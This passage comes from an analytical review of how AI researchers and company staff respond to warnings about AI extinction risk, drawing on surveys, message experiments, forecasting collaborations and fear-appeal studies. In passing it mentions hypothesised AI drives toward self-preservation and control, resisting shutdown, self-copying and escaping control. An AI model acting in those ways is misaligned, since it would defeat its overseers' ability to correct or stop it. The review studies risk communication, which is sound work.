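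Participants who accepted the alignment argument were about as likely to say no to working on alignment as those who rejected it (68% and 69% of the 50 people who answered both questions). This comparison is unreliable because the interviewer skipped questions with some sceptics, and the sceptics who were asked were probably more open-minded. The result fits Witte's theory that people need a remedy they can carry out as well as a threat they believe in, but it doesn't confirm the theory, because nobody measured how frightened the participants were or how capable they felt.

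None of the 12 people who reported new action had said they were interested in alignment research. They had either said no or given no answer. Of those who said no, 25% later reported new action. If the same rate applied to people who were possibly interested, there would be only about a 4% chance that none of the 11 who replied would report any. The analysis included many comparisons, so a few odd results should be expected, and this one supports only a modest warning that a polite expression of interest is poor evidence that a person will act.

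Asking people at the end of the interview whether they had changed their minds gave a better sign. Their answers correlated fairly strongly (0.49) with a lasting effect months later, and nobody who answered no reported new action. Here too, the interviewer avoided asking people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds.

The coding of the transcripts was also rough, since one person who knew what the study was about did most of it and no one checked all of it. Finally, the interviews took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Most participants could only imagine the systems whose danger they were judging, so listeners today might be easier to convince that AGI is possible and less surprised by the arguments.

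### How the wording changes the estimate

Surveys reach many more people than interviews do, but researchers can't ask respondents what they mean. Since 2016, AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has asked authors at leading AI conferences and journals about the future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the group's 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Everyone who finished the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, one that was the same for everybody and one that came in three randomly assigned versions. The medians (the answers that half of respondents were at or below) come from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method.

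| Outcome the question asked about | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| The long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| AI advances cause human extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% |

The estimates in the second and last rows can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances might cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents didn't necessarily contradict themselves. But the estimate was twice as high for the question that named a cause, perhaps because a described route to disaster is easier to imagine than a disaster in general. The gap may also exaggerate the difference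 in opinion. People like round numbers, and if many answers are 5% or 10%, a small shift can move the median from one to the other.

Adding a deadline should have lowered the estimate, if anything, but the median did not change. Elsewhere in the survey, a change of wording moved answers by decades. In the journal version (Grace and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047, but they did not give the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable until 2116.

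AI Impacts reports that Karger and colleagues (2023) found an even larger effect of wording. They showed people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The participants' estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a fair reply about the median, but it doesn't show which way of asking gets closer to what people believe.

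AI Impacts also found a median of 5% in 2016 and 2022, but its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions a survey by Zhang and colleagues that found 2% on a similar question. Individual answers varied widely. According to AI Impacts, between a third and a half of participants in 2023 gave 10% or more, depending on the question.

Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, paid respondents, and heard from 15%. The best evidence against the suspicion is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part to raise an alarm. But if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer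 may not reflect much thought. AI Impacts calls experts' forecasts inconsistent and unreliable, and values them mainly as proof that not all researchers are confident of safety.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published by AI Impacts in September 2026, gives the results of a later survey. SMARTmania reports that 1,489 people estimated the probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. Given the number of answers, the median seems to combine different versions of the question. The combined median in 2023 was 5%, so if the two are comparable, it doubled in about 14 months. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, and the preference for round numbers applies here too. The survey dates from December 2024, so it can't show how researchers reacted to events in 2025 or 2026.

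The figure that Scher gave TVW matches this newer median. He described it as the chance that AI kills everyone, but the survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive and permanently lose control of their future. Based on some respondents' written comments, AI Impacts warns that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the figure. A researcher who looks up the question and notices the difference might trust the rest of the warning less.

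### What researchers worry about most

A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report asking researchers an open question in June and July 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 authors of AI papers, kept 4,260 completed surveys and received 3,718 answers to this question. Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk, well below malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

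The 3% depends partly on how the researchers sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall into up to three categories. At least 88% of the answers were therefore about something else. More people were worried about hype (5.1%) than about existential risk.

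This is compatible with AI Impacts' results. An open question elicits what comes to mind first, and asking for "one thing" leaves out a person's other concerns. A question about the probability of extinction also gets answers from people who had never thought about it before. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, at least a third of participants thought each of eleven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, so researchers can clearly worry about several things at once.

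The same respondents could also answer differently within one survey, depending on the question format. When O'Donovan and colleagues offered a list of possible harms to choose from, the use of people's data without consent came in the top three, along with disinformation and cybercrime. In answer to the open question, only 4.0% wrote about privacy and 1.1% about training data. People tick the harms they agree with on a list, including ones that few would have thought to write down.

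Each team criticizes the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they could foresee the future, and that asking for a probability hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risk. AI Impacts objects that the other survey had a response rate of 4% and did not report any attempt to measure whether respondents were typical. O'Donovan and colleagues put their response rate at 7.6%, which is the share of invited people who started the survey. AI Impacts has better evidence about who took part, but only the open question is useful for learning what researchers think about unprompted.

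Most researchers probably neither dismiss the danger outright nor have it on their minds. Asking them to rank extinction above misinformation starts an argument, which someone warning them could avoid by asking for a particular safety test instead. About a quarter of the open-ended answers blamed what users do with AI, such as misusing or overusing it. Yet two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects, so a request that treats researchers as responsible may meet less resistance than their stated worries suggest.

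The survey also supports the interview findings about AGI. Among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, about 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. Those who thought it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Convincing a sceptic that AGI is coming could therefore make her more cautious or more eager, and a warning that is mostly about how powerful AI will become risks making her more eager.

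### Industry, universities and the AI companies

The evidence is mixed on whether AI researchers in industry worry less about AI than other researchers do. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They also named hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%) more often as their main worry, and hardly ever named the environment. The study did not report a difference on existential risk. Gates found no large difference between industry and universities in sympathy for the two arguments, though academics were slightly more willing to work on alignment. In AI Impacts' 2022 data, people in industry were more worried than academics.

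So if motivated reasoning affects researchers' views, it doesn't show up as a simple divide between those who are paid by companies and those who aren't. But "industry" in these studies means any firm that employs AI researchers. Very few such firms train the most capable models, and an engineer at a bank has little to lose if Anthropic delays a release.

None of these surveys drew a representative sample of staff at AI companies. Outsiders hear mostly from people who chose to speak. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that it found the interviewees through its own contacts,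 that mostly people with something to say agreed to take part, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Signatures on staff letters have a similar bias, because people who disagree or fear for their jobs don't sign.

When Coxon resigned, he said that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. This may be true of most of his former colleagues, or only of those he talked to. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backed him up, putting the chance above 10% over the next decade, according to the L.A. Times. But Hubinger works on aligning AI systems with human values, so he is hardly a typical engineer.

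What a warner should do depends on how widely staff already believe the risk is serious. If most staff already put it at 10%, another argument for the danger will add little. They more likely lack a specific piece of work they could do about it, as the interested academics did, or the authority to do it. If only safety teams hold such estimates, the engineers and product managers around them still need reasons to believe the warning. A company-wide average could hide this difference, so a useful survey would report each kind of job separately. It would also have to sample staff at random and keep them anonymous, even from their managers. The companies could do this fairly easily because they already have the employee list that an outside researcher would need.

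## Tests of messages about AI risk

Everyone Gates interviewed in 2022 heard the same two arguments, so the interviews can't show whether a different version of those arguments would have worked better. Other studies have compared messages, but they tested them on machine-learning researchers, forecasters and members of the public rather than the staff of AI companies.

### Technical and philosophical texts

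The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt distinguishes two approaches to AI safety. The engineering approach is to start from problems in existing systems and ask which of them will get worse, while the philosophical approach is to start from thought experiments about very advanced systems. Gates's interviews suggested that researchers have more patience for the engineering approach, and Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, tested this on a small scale.

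Researchers approached randomly selected authors from three machine-learning conferences held in 2021. About 28 of them went through eight texts and talks on AI safety, which took three and a half hours at the suggested pace. Participants rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI* came first on the combined scores. Gates's talk about the interviews came second, and Sam Bowman's essay for language researchers came third, ahead of pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research was sixth. An essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, probably the two most direct about existential risk, came last. In written comments, readers asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers, and they disliked philosophy, speculation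 and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns think Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces are excellent, but they concluded that what people in the effective altruism movement like may not work on machine-learning researchers. They thought short technical primers and lists of problems to start on would serve these researchers better.

The scores don't measure persuasion, though, because nobody asked the 28 researchers whether a text had changed their estimate of the danger. Someone might dislike Carlsmith's talk and still be worried by it. A reader of the post by Gates and Burns pointed out that Steinhardt's series spends little time on AI risk, and that an article on an unrelated topic could have scored highest.

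It is also unclear what the readers were responding to, because the eight items differ in technical level, length, format, author and how bluntly they describe the danger. The readers could see who had written each one, so a preference for Steinhardt over Carlsmith may be a preference for hearing from a machine-learning researcher. Everyone also went through the items in the same order. Russell, Bowman and Steinhardt came early, while Carlsmith and Cotra came in the middle, when people may have been tired or already irritated. Order can't explain the whole ranking, because Gates's talk came seventh but had the second-highest score.

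The order of neighbouring places in the ranking means very little. Steinhardt's average liking score was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, and another reader calculated that a gap at least that large would appear about 29% of the time if people liked the two equally. That calculation treats the scores as if they came from separate groups of people. Using the difference between each person's two scores would be better, but the sample would still be only 28 people.

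One commenter made the more basic objection that this kind of research assumes the arguments are right and only the framing is wrong. The commenter argued that if knowledgeable researchers rank the danger lower than the organisers do, it would be worth finding out why. Someone else replied that researchers may have different goals, and that a selfish person could rationally work on AI even if the risk is high. Gates pointed to the interviews, in which researchers were asked for their reasons.

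The ranking still holds despite the objection, but a warner can do less with it. If a researcher rejects Carlsmith's argument because she has found a weak premise, giving her Steinhardt's series instead will get a better score without addressing that premise, and she will have agreed only to a milder claim. Another reader worried that gentle introductions might lead people to work on problems with little bearing on catastrophe.

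### Four readings assigned at random

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* avoids two of these weaknesses, because he assigned the readings at random and asked people about their beliefs both before and after they read them. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

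Each participant read one of four short passages. Three were warnings: Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which Gates and Burns had also used; Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is largely about other technologies; and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth, a control, was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI that mentions neither AGI nor extinction. Before and after reading, participants said how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

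Participants' answers moved slightly towards concern, but there was no significant difference between the readings. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing, though it had come fifth in an earlier comparison that included Steinhardt and Bowman. Such ratings depend on the other readings in the comparison. One participant complained that a reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Gates and Burns's readers had made similar complaints.

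Only 87 people continued from the reading to the final part. Losing 24 people made the sample smaller and could also have biased the comparison, because those who found a warning absurd may have been the most likely to close the survey.

The answers fell into two clusters. People with the "tool" view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. People with the "agent" view expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters help explain why a single argument might achieve little. A warning that AI will resist shutdown sounds like a category mistake to someone who thinks of AI as a tool, so the person giving it may have to discuss what kind of thing AI is before discussing its dangers.

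Participants who knew AI safety vocabulary were less likely to hold the tool view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises, and recommends that people giving warnings start by explaining the concepts.

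That recommendation goes further than the data support. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it, so concern may produce familiarity. A third factor, such as having friends in AI safety, could produce both. The safety researchers in the sample, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that supported the study, know the terms because of their job and were far more worried than anyone else. They could create much of the correlation by themselves, even if learning the terms had no effect on anyone. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Testing the recommendation would require teaching the concepts to a random half of a group of researchers and comparing their views with those of the other half.

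The survey's best-known figure also needs correcting. According to the abstract, only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body, 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of the idea, and probably more.

Before the reading, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. This less noticed result may be more useful to someone who wants safety work done, because an expert who holds both views might reject an argument that disaster is likely and still agree to work on preventing it.

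### What 87 people can show

A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Statisticians call a study's chance of detecting a real difference its power, and usually aim for 80%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, a study comparing two groups needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each group to reach that power. Here *d* is the difference between the groups' average answers, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers spread.

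Field's study had 87 people in four groups of about 22, for which the formula gives a *d* of about 0.85. In his survey, responses to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 points on the five-point scale. The study could therefore reliably detect a warning's effect only if the warning moved people about one point further than the WIRED article did, which is the distance from "neutral" to "disagree". Few people move that far after reading for five minutes. Combining the three warning groups and comparing them with the control group would lower the threshold only to about 0.7 standard deviations.

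Asking people the same question beforehand reduces the number of participants needed, because the researcher can adjust for each person's first answer. If *r* is the correlation between people's first and second answers, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*². The "with earlier answers" columns in the table use an *r* of 0.7.

| True difference (standard deviations) | People needed per group | Needed with earlier answers | Chance that 22 per group detect it | Chance with earlier answers |
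|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 22 | 11 | 80% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 63 | 32 | 38% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 175 | 89 | 17% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 390 | 200 | 10% | 15% |

Field did ask participants beforehand, so 0.85 is a pessimistic figure for his study. If *r* was 0.7, the smallest difference he could reliably detect was about 0.6 standard deviations, or 0.7 points on the scale. His participants' answers barely changed, so *r* may have been higher. If it was 0.9, the smallest difference would be about 0.37 standard deviations, or a little under half a point.

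A difference of 0.2 is small but could matter. Suppose half of a company's 1,000 staff are worried enough to raise the subject with a manager. A message that raised everyone's worry by 0.2 standard deviations would increase that share to 58%, or about 80 more people. Even with the earlier answers and an *r* of 0.7, a study of Field's size would miss an effect this small about 85% of the time.

The null result makes it unlikely that any of the three warnings was far more persuasive than an ordinary news article. One warning could still have been modestly better than the others, or could have modestly backfired. Field interprets the lack of movement as evidence of robust worldviews and perhaps defensiveness. He may be right, but a study this small would probably have found no effect even if every participant had been moderately open to persuasion.

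### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a case in which people became more worried after hearing a blunt argument about extinction, even though Gates and Burns's ranking might suggest that such an argument is a poor way to start. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard summarising the book. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

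About 180 people attended the event. The organisers asked them before and after it how likely AI is to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers could be matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
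|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing before. People also grew more confident in their estimates, newcomers most of all.

There was no control group, and Soares is both the speaker and a co-author of the paper. A comparison audience that heard a talk on another subject, or a critic's talk on this one, would show how much of the rise came from his arguments. Some of it could come from answering the same question twice in an hour, or from feeling pressure to agree with a persuasive speaker, though the anonymous polling reduces that pressure. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely under the best-fitting hypothesis as under one in which rises and falls are equally likely. This is evidence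 against chance as the explanation, but it doesn't distinguish between the other possible causes. They also chose the best-fitting hypothesis after seeing the data, which inflates the ratio.

Audience members answered in wide bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a move from 59% to 61% would count as a rise of 20 points and a move from 41% to 59% as no change. These errors may cancel out across the audience, but they make the average change a rough estimate.

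The pattern by familiarity may be misleading because the organisers asked people only after the event how much they had already heard. Someone who has just learned a lot may look back and decide that she knew very little, in which case a large change of mind would have caused the low rating of earlier knowledge. The organisers should have asked this question in the first survey.

If the pattern is real, the talk would probably move staff at AI companies less than the average visitor to a book talk, since the staff have presumably heard these arguments more often. But two experts lowering their estimates is too little evidence to show that such a talk backfires on experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. People who had already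 heard the arguments may also have learned nothing new from the talk.

The audience's median estimate before the talk was already in the 40–60% band, whereas AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The talk made the audience somewhat more worried, but these were people willing to spend an evening on the subject, and a sceptical engineer would probably not have come.

### Months of argument

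In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make forecasts, brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists in particular dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They spent four months on the task and had incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. Specialists put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

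Karger and colleagues think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when they could not soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. This evidence covers only the believers, but sceptics can hold on to their views about 2100 with just as little chance of being proved wrong soon.

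The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a study with a smaller group and a single topic. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks in April and May 2023 during which 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants read, wrote and talked by video. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

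The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years, so a future in which people live comfortably under the control of machines would not count. Nearly all the change was among the concerned participants, and some of it had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

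Laziness and misunderstanding are poor explanations for the disagreement between the concerned participants and the sceptics, since both groups worked hard and could summarise each other's arguments well. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Much of the dispute was about timing, since the sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years and the concerned group gave 40%.

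This reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the history of species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and no single fact would overturn either. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might bring the two sides together. One of the best it found was whether independent evaluators would find dangerous abilities in an AI system, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics said a real demonstration would shift their views, although theory had not.

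The institute chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so the project provides little evidence about undecided people. It also had no comparison group of forecasters who spent the eight weeks without an opponent. Such meetings seldom convert people in other fields either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with an opponent whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers that the paper classed as complicated.

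Both sides in the 2022 tournament turned out to have underestimated AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI went on to achieve on four benchmarks, and superforecasters only 9.7%. Across all the questions settled so far, however, people who forecast the near future accurately were no more or less worried about the long run than people who did badly, which weakens any argument for concern based on these numbers.

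Expectations about the speed of AI progress seem to affect how much risk people see. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid by 2030. The survey didn't test persuasion, since the experts only imagined the two scenarios. Still, when a listener expects slow progress, it may be better to discuss the pace of AI before its dangers. The risk, as noted earlier, is that the listener becomes more eager to build AI.

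The sceptics' comments suggest that a warner could argue for precautions without trying to raise their estimates of the risk. Some of them regarded a 1% risk as high. One thought policy should be the same whether the chance that most of humanity dies is 1% or 25%, because both are far too high. Eighty hours of argument did not raise that person's estimate to 25%, but they could agree to a precaution without accepting that figure. Similarly, Field's experts called the risks overstated but still wanted researchers to be concerned about them.

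### Larger tests on the public

Tests on the public have much more statistical power because researchers can pay thousands of people to read a message. Several such tests have appeared since 2025.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain on how different portrayals of AI's risks affect what people think. More than 10,000 people took part, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. People who had seen dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about present-day harms and considered them more pressing than the catastrophic risks. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not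 automatically come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomes the result, quotes her describing warnings of catastrophe as "sci-fi doom" and objects to the phrase.

An engineer who works on fairness or privacy might resist a warning about extinction because she thinks it will take support away from her own field. The experiments offer some evidence against that worry, but they measured public concern, not company spending. People can become more concerned about one risk without becoming less concerned about another, but a company's safety budget is limited, so money for one team can come out of another's.

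In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction is a poor theme for mobilising the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture themselves in the story. They report that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raise concern, and that a message test with 1,063 respondents supports this. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so he has practical experience of the problem but also an interest in defending a particular strategy.

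This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, since a warning about extinction can leave other worries intact and still be less effective at getting people to act. But it applies poorly to developers. Campaigners want the public to demand regulation, and anger about jobs might lead people to do so. Someone who wants an AI company to test its next model for attempts to escape control needs the company to worry about that specific danger, and a researcher worried about unemployment would reasonably work on something else.

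*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. Critics say that describing AI as if it thinks and decides misleads readers. Between January and May 2026, the researchers gave Americans recruited online a packet of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Each packet had two versions with the same content, one edited to describe the systems in human terms and the other to avoid doing so. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and 815 passed a reading test.

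The human-like wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. This null result is informative because about 360 people read each kind of wording across the two technologies, enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations even without the earlier answers. Hou and colleagues also used a statistical method that can provide evidence of no effect, and it did so on 12 of 13 measures. People who warn about AI risk probably don't need to argue over whether to write that an AI "wants" something, although repeated exposure over years might have effects that one session doesn't.

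The same experiment included a fifth packet, called "Doomsday", made of published articles about catastrophic risks. After reading it, the 97 participants were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. It was unclear whether they became more worried about humans losing control, and the survey questions on that subject differed before and after. Hou and colleagues also assigned this packet at random, but they analysed it by comparing readers' answers before and after reading, so answering the survey twice could have contributed to the changes.

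The loss of confidence in testing should worry anyone who warns developers, because many warnings end by asking for more safety tests. If a frightening text convinces an engineer that tests are useless, it lowers what Witte calls efficacy, and she has less reason to run them. The readers were members of the public who knew little about testing, and an engineer with experience of it may be harder to discourage. Someone writing a warning could guard against the effect by describing a test that found a dangerous fault in time for the company to fix it.

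How far the other results apply to developers depends on what caused the effect in each test. Developers know more about AI than the public does, and in the Harvard audience, people who knew more changed their views less. Unlike the online volunteers, developers also have their work and income at stake. But they can follow technical evidence that most people would not understand. The public tests show that a single reading session can change what people say about AI. They measured answers on a screen, though, and people often fail to act on the attitudes they report.

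### Testing the developers themselves

Comparing two messages with 390 people each would need 780 participants, or about 400 if everyone also answers the questions before reading a message. That is feasible with AI researchers in general, since AI Impacts' 2023 survey reached several times as many. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) included a short experiment on about 1,180 AI researchers and members of the public. Participants were asked to imagine working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Their support for the project depended on which of three versions of the scenario they read. Researchers could use the same method to test two warnings about loss of control.

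Staff at the leading companies are fewer and harder to reach, and a company would have to agree to the test. The experimenters would also have to decide what to vary. Gates and Burns compared whole texts by different people, so they couldn't separate the effect of the technical content from that of the messenger. Editing one text into two versions, as Hou and colleagues did, would solve this. One version could argue from thought experiments about superintelligence and the other from faults found in the company's current models, with the same author, length and request. If the request were to spend an afternoon checking a particular safeguard, the experimenters could count how many people turned up.

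## Experiments with frightening messages on other subjects

Most tests of AI warnings measured what people thought, usually after a single session. Researchers in public health and climate communication have run much larger experiments, some of which also recorded what people did. Their results help show whether frightened people act, avoid the subject or give up.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

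Psychologists have argued about the effects of frightening messages since at least 1953, when Janis and Feshbach described three defensive reactions to them. *Appeal to fear in health care* reports their finding that people may stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker, or avoid the message by forgetting it or playing down the threat.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles on messages meant to frighten people into doing something, such as getting vaccinated or wearing a bicycle helmet. The articles covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared a group that received a frightening message with a group that received a less frightening message, a neutral one or none.

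On average, the frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, on a measure that combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour. At that size, about 61% of people who saw the more frightening message would score above the comparison group's average, instead of the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

The effect varied with the message and the audience:

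| Message or audience | Samples | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Message includes an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 |
| Message has no efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 |
| Asks for a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 |
| Asks for a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 |
| University students | 145 | 0.34 |
| General population | 45 | 0.14 |
| Mentions death and asks people to give up a source of self-esteem | 18 | −0.11 |

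An efficacy statement assures people that they can carry out the recommended action or that it will work. The strong form of Witte's extended parallel process model predicts that a frightening message does harm if it offers no workable remedy. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages without an efficacy statement still worked, though about half as well as those with one, and they found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired on average.

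This is good evidence against the strong prediction for health messages, but it doesn't show how people who feel helpless respond. A smoker who reads about lung cancer already knows that people can quit, even if the message doesn't mention it, whereas an employee who thinks nobody can slow the AI race knows of no remedy.

The results of single experiments also varied widely. In one by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message raised people's intentions by 0.81 standard deviations when it included an efficacy statement and had no effect when it didn't. But in a small experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, the message did better without an efficacy statement than in any of the three versions that had one. Some experiments have found that frightening messages do harm. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, Nyhan and colleagues showed people images of sick children to promote vaccination,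 and the images strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

The only negative average in the table came from messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning. This result is suggestive, but with 18 samples it could easily be chance. An engineer who is proud of the models she builds might react similarly to a warning about extinction.

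Making a message more frightening may not help much. In 21 samples that allowed the comparison, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones. The estimate was imprecise (difference −0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24), so extra fear could still help or hurt modestly. Someone warning an AI company would probably do better to use an extra paragraph to explain the remedy than to describe the catastrophe.

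*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing dispute over whether frightening messages work. Kok and colleagues argue that they are effective only in very rare cases. The dispute is hard to settle partly because only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how afraid people were. When a message worked, the reason might have been disgust, anger or new information rather than fear.

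### "Doom and gloom" in 63 countries

Climate change resembles the AI problem more closely than smoking does, because no one can solve it alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of motivating people, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message that presented scientific facts about the effects of climate change in an alarming style. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

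Afterwards, participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies against it, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do tedious work to have trees planted. Each page contained 60 numbers, and they had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for one real tree, up to eight.

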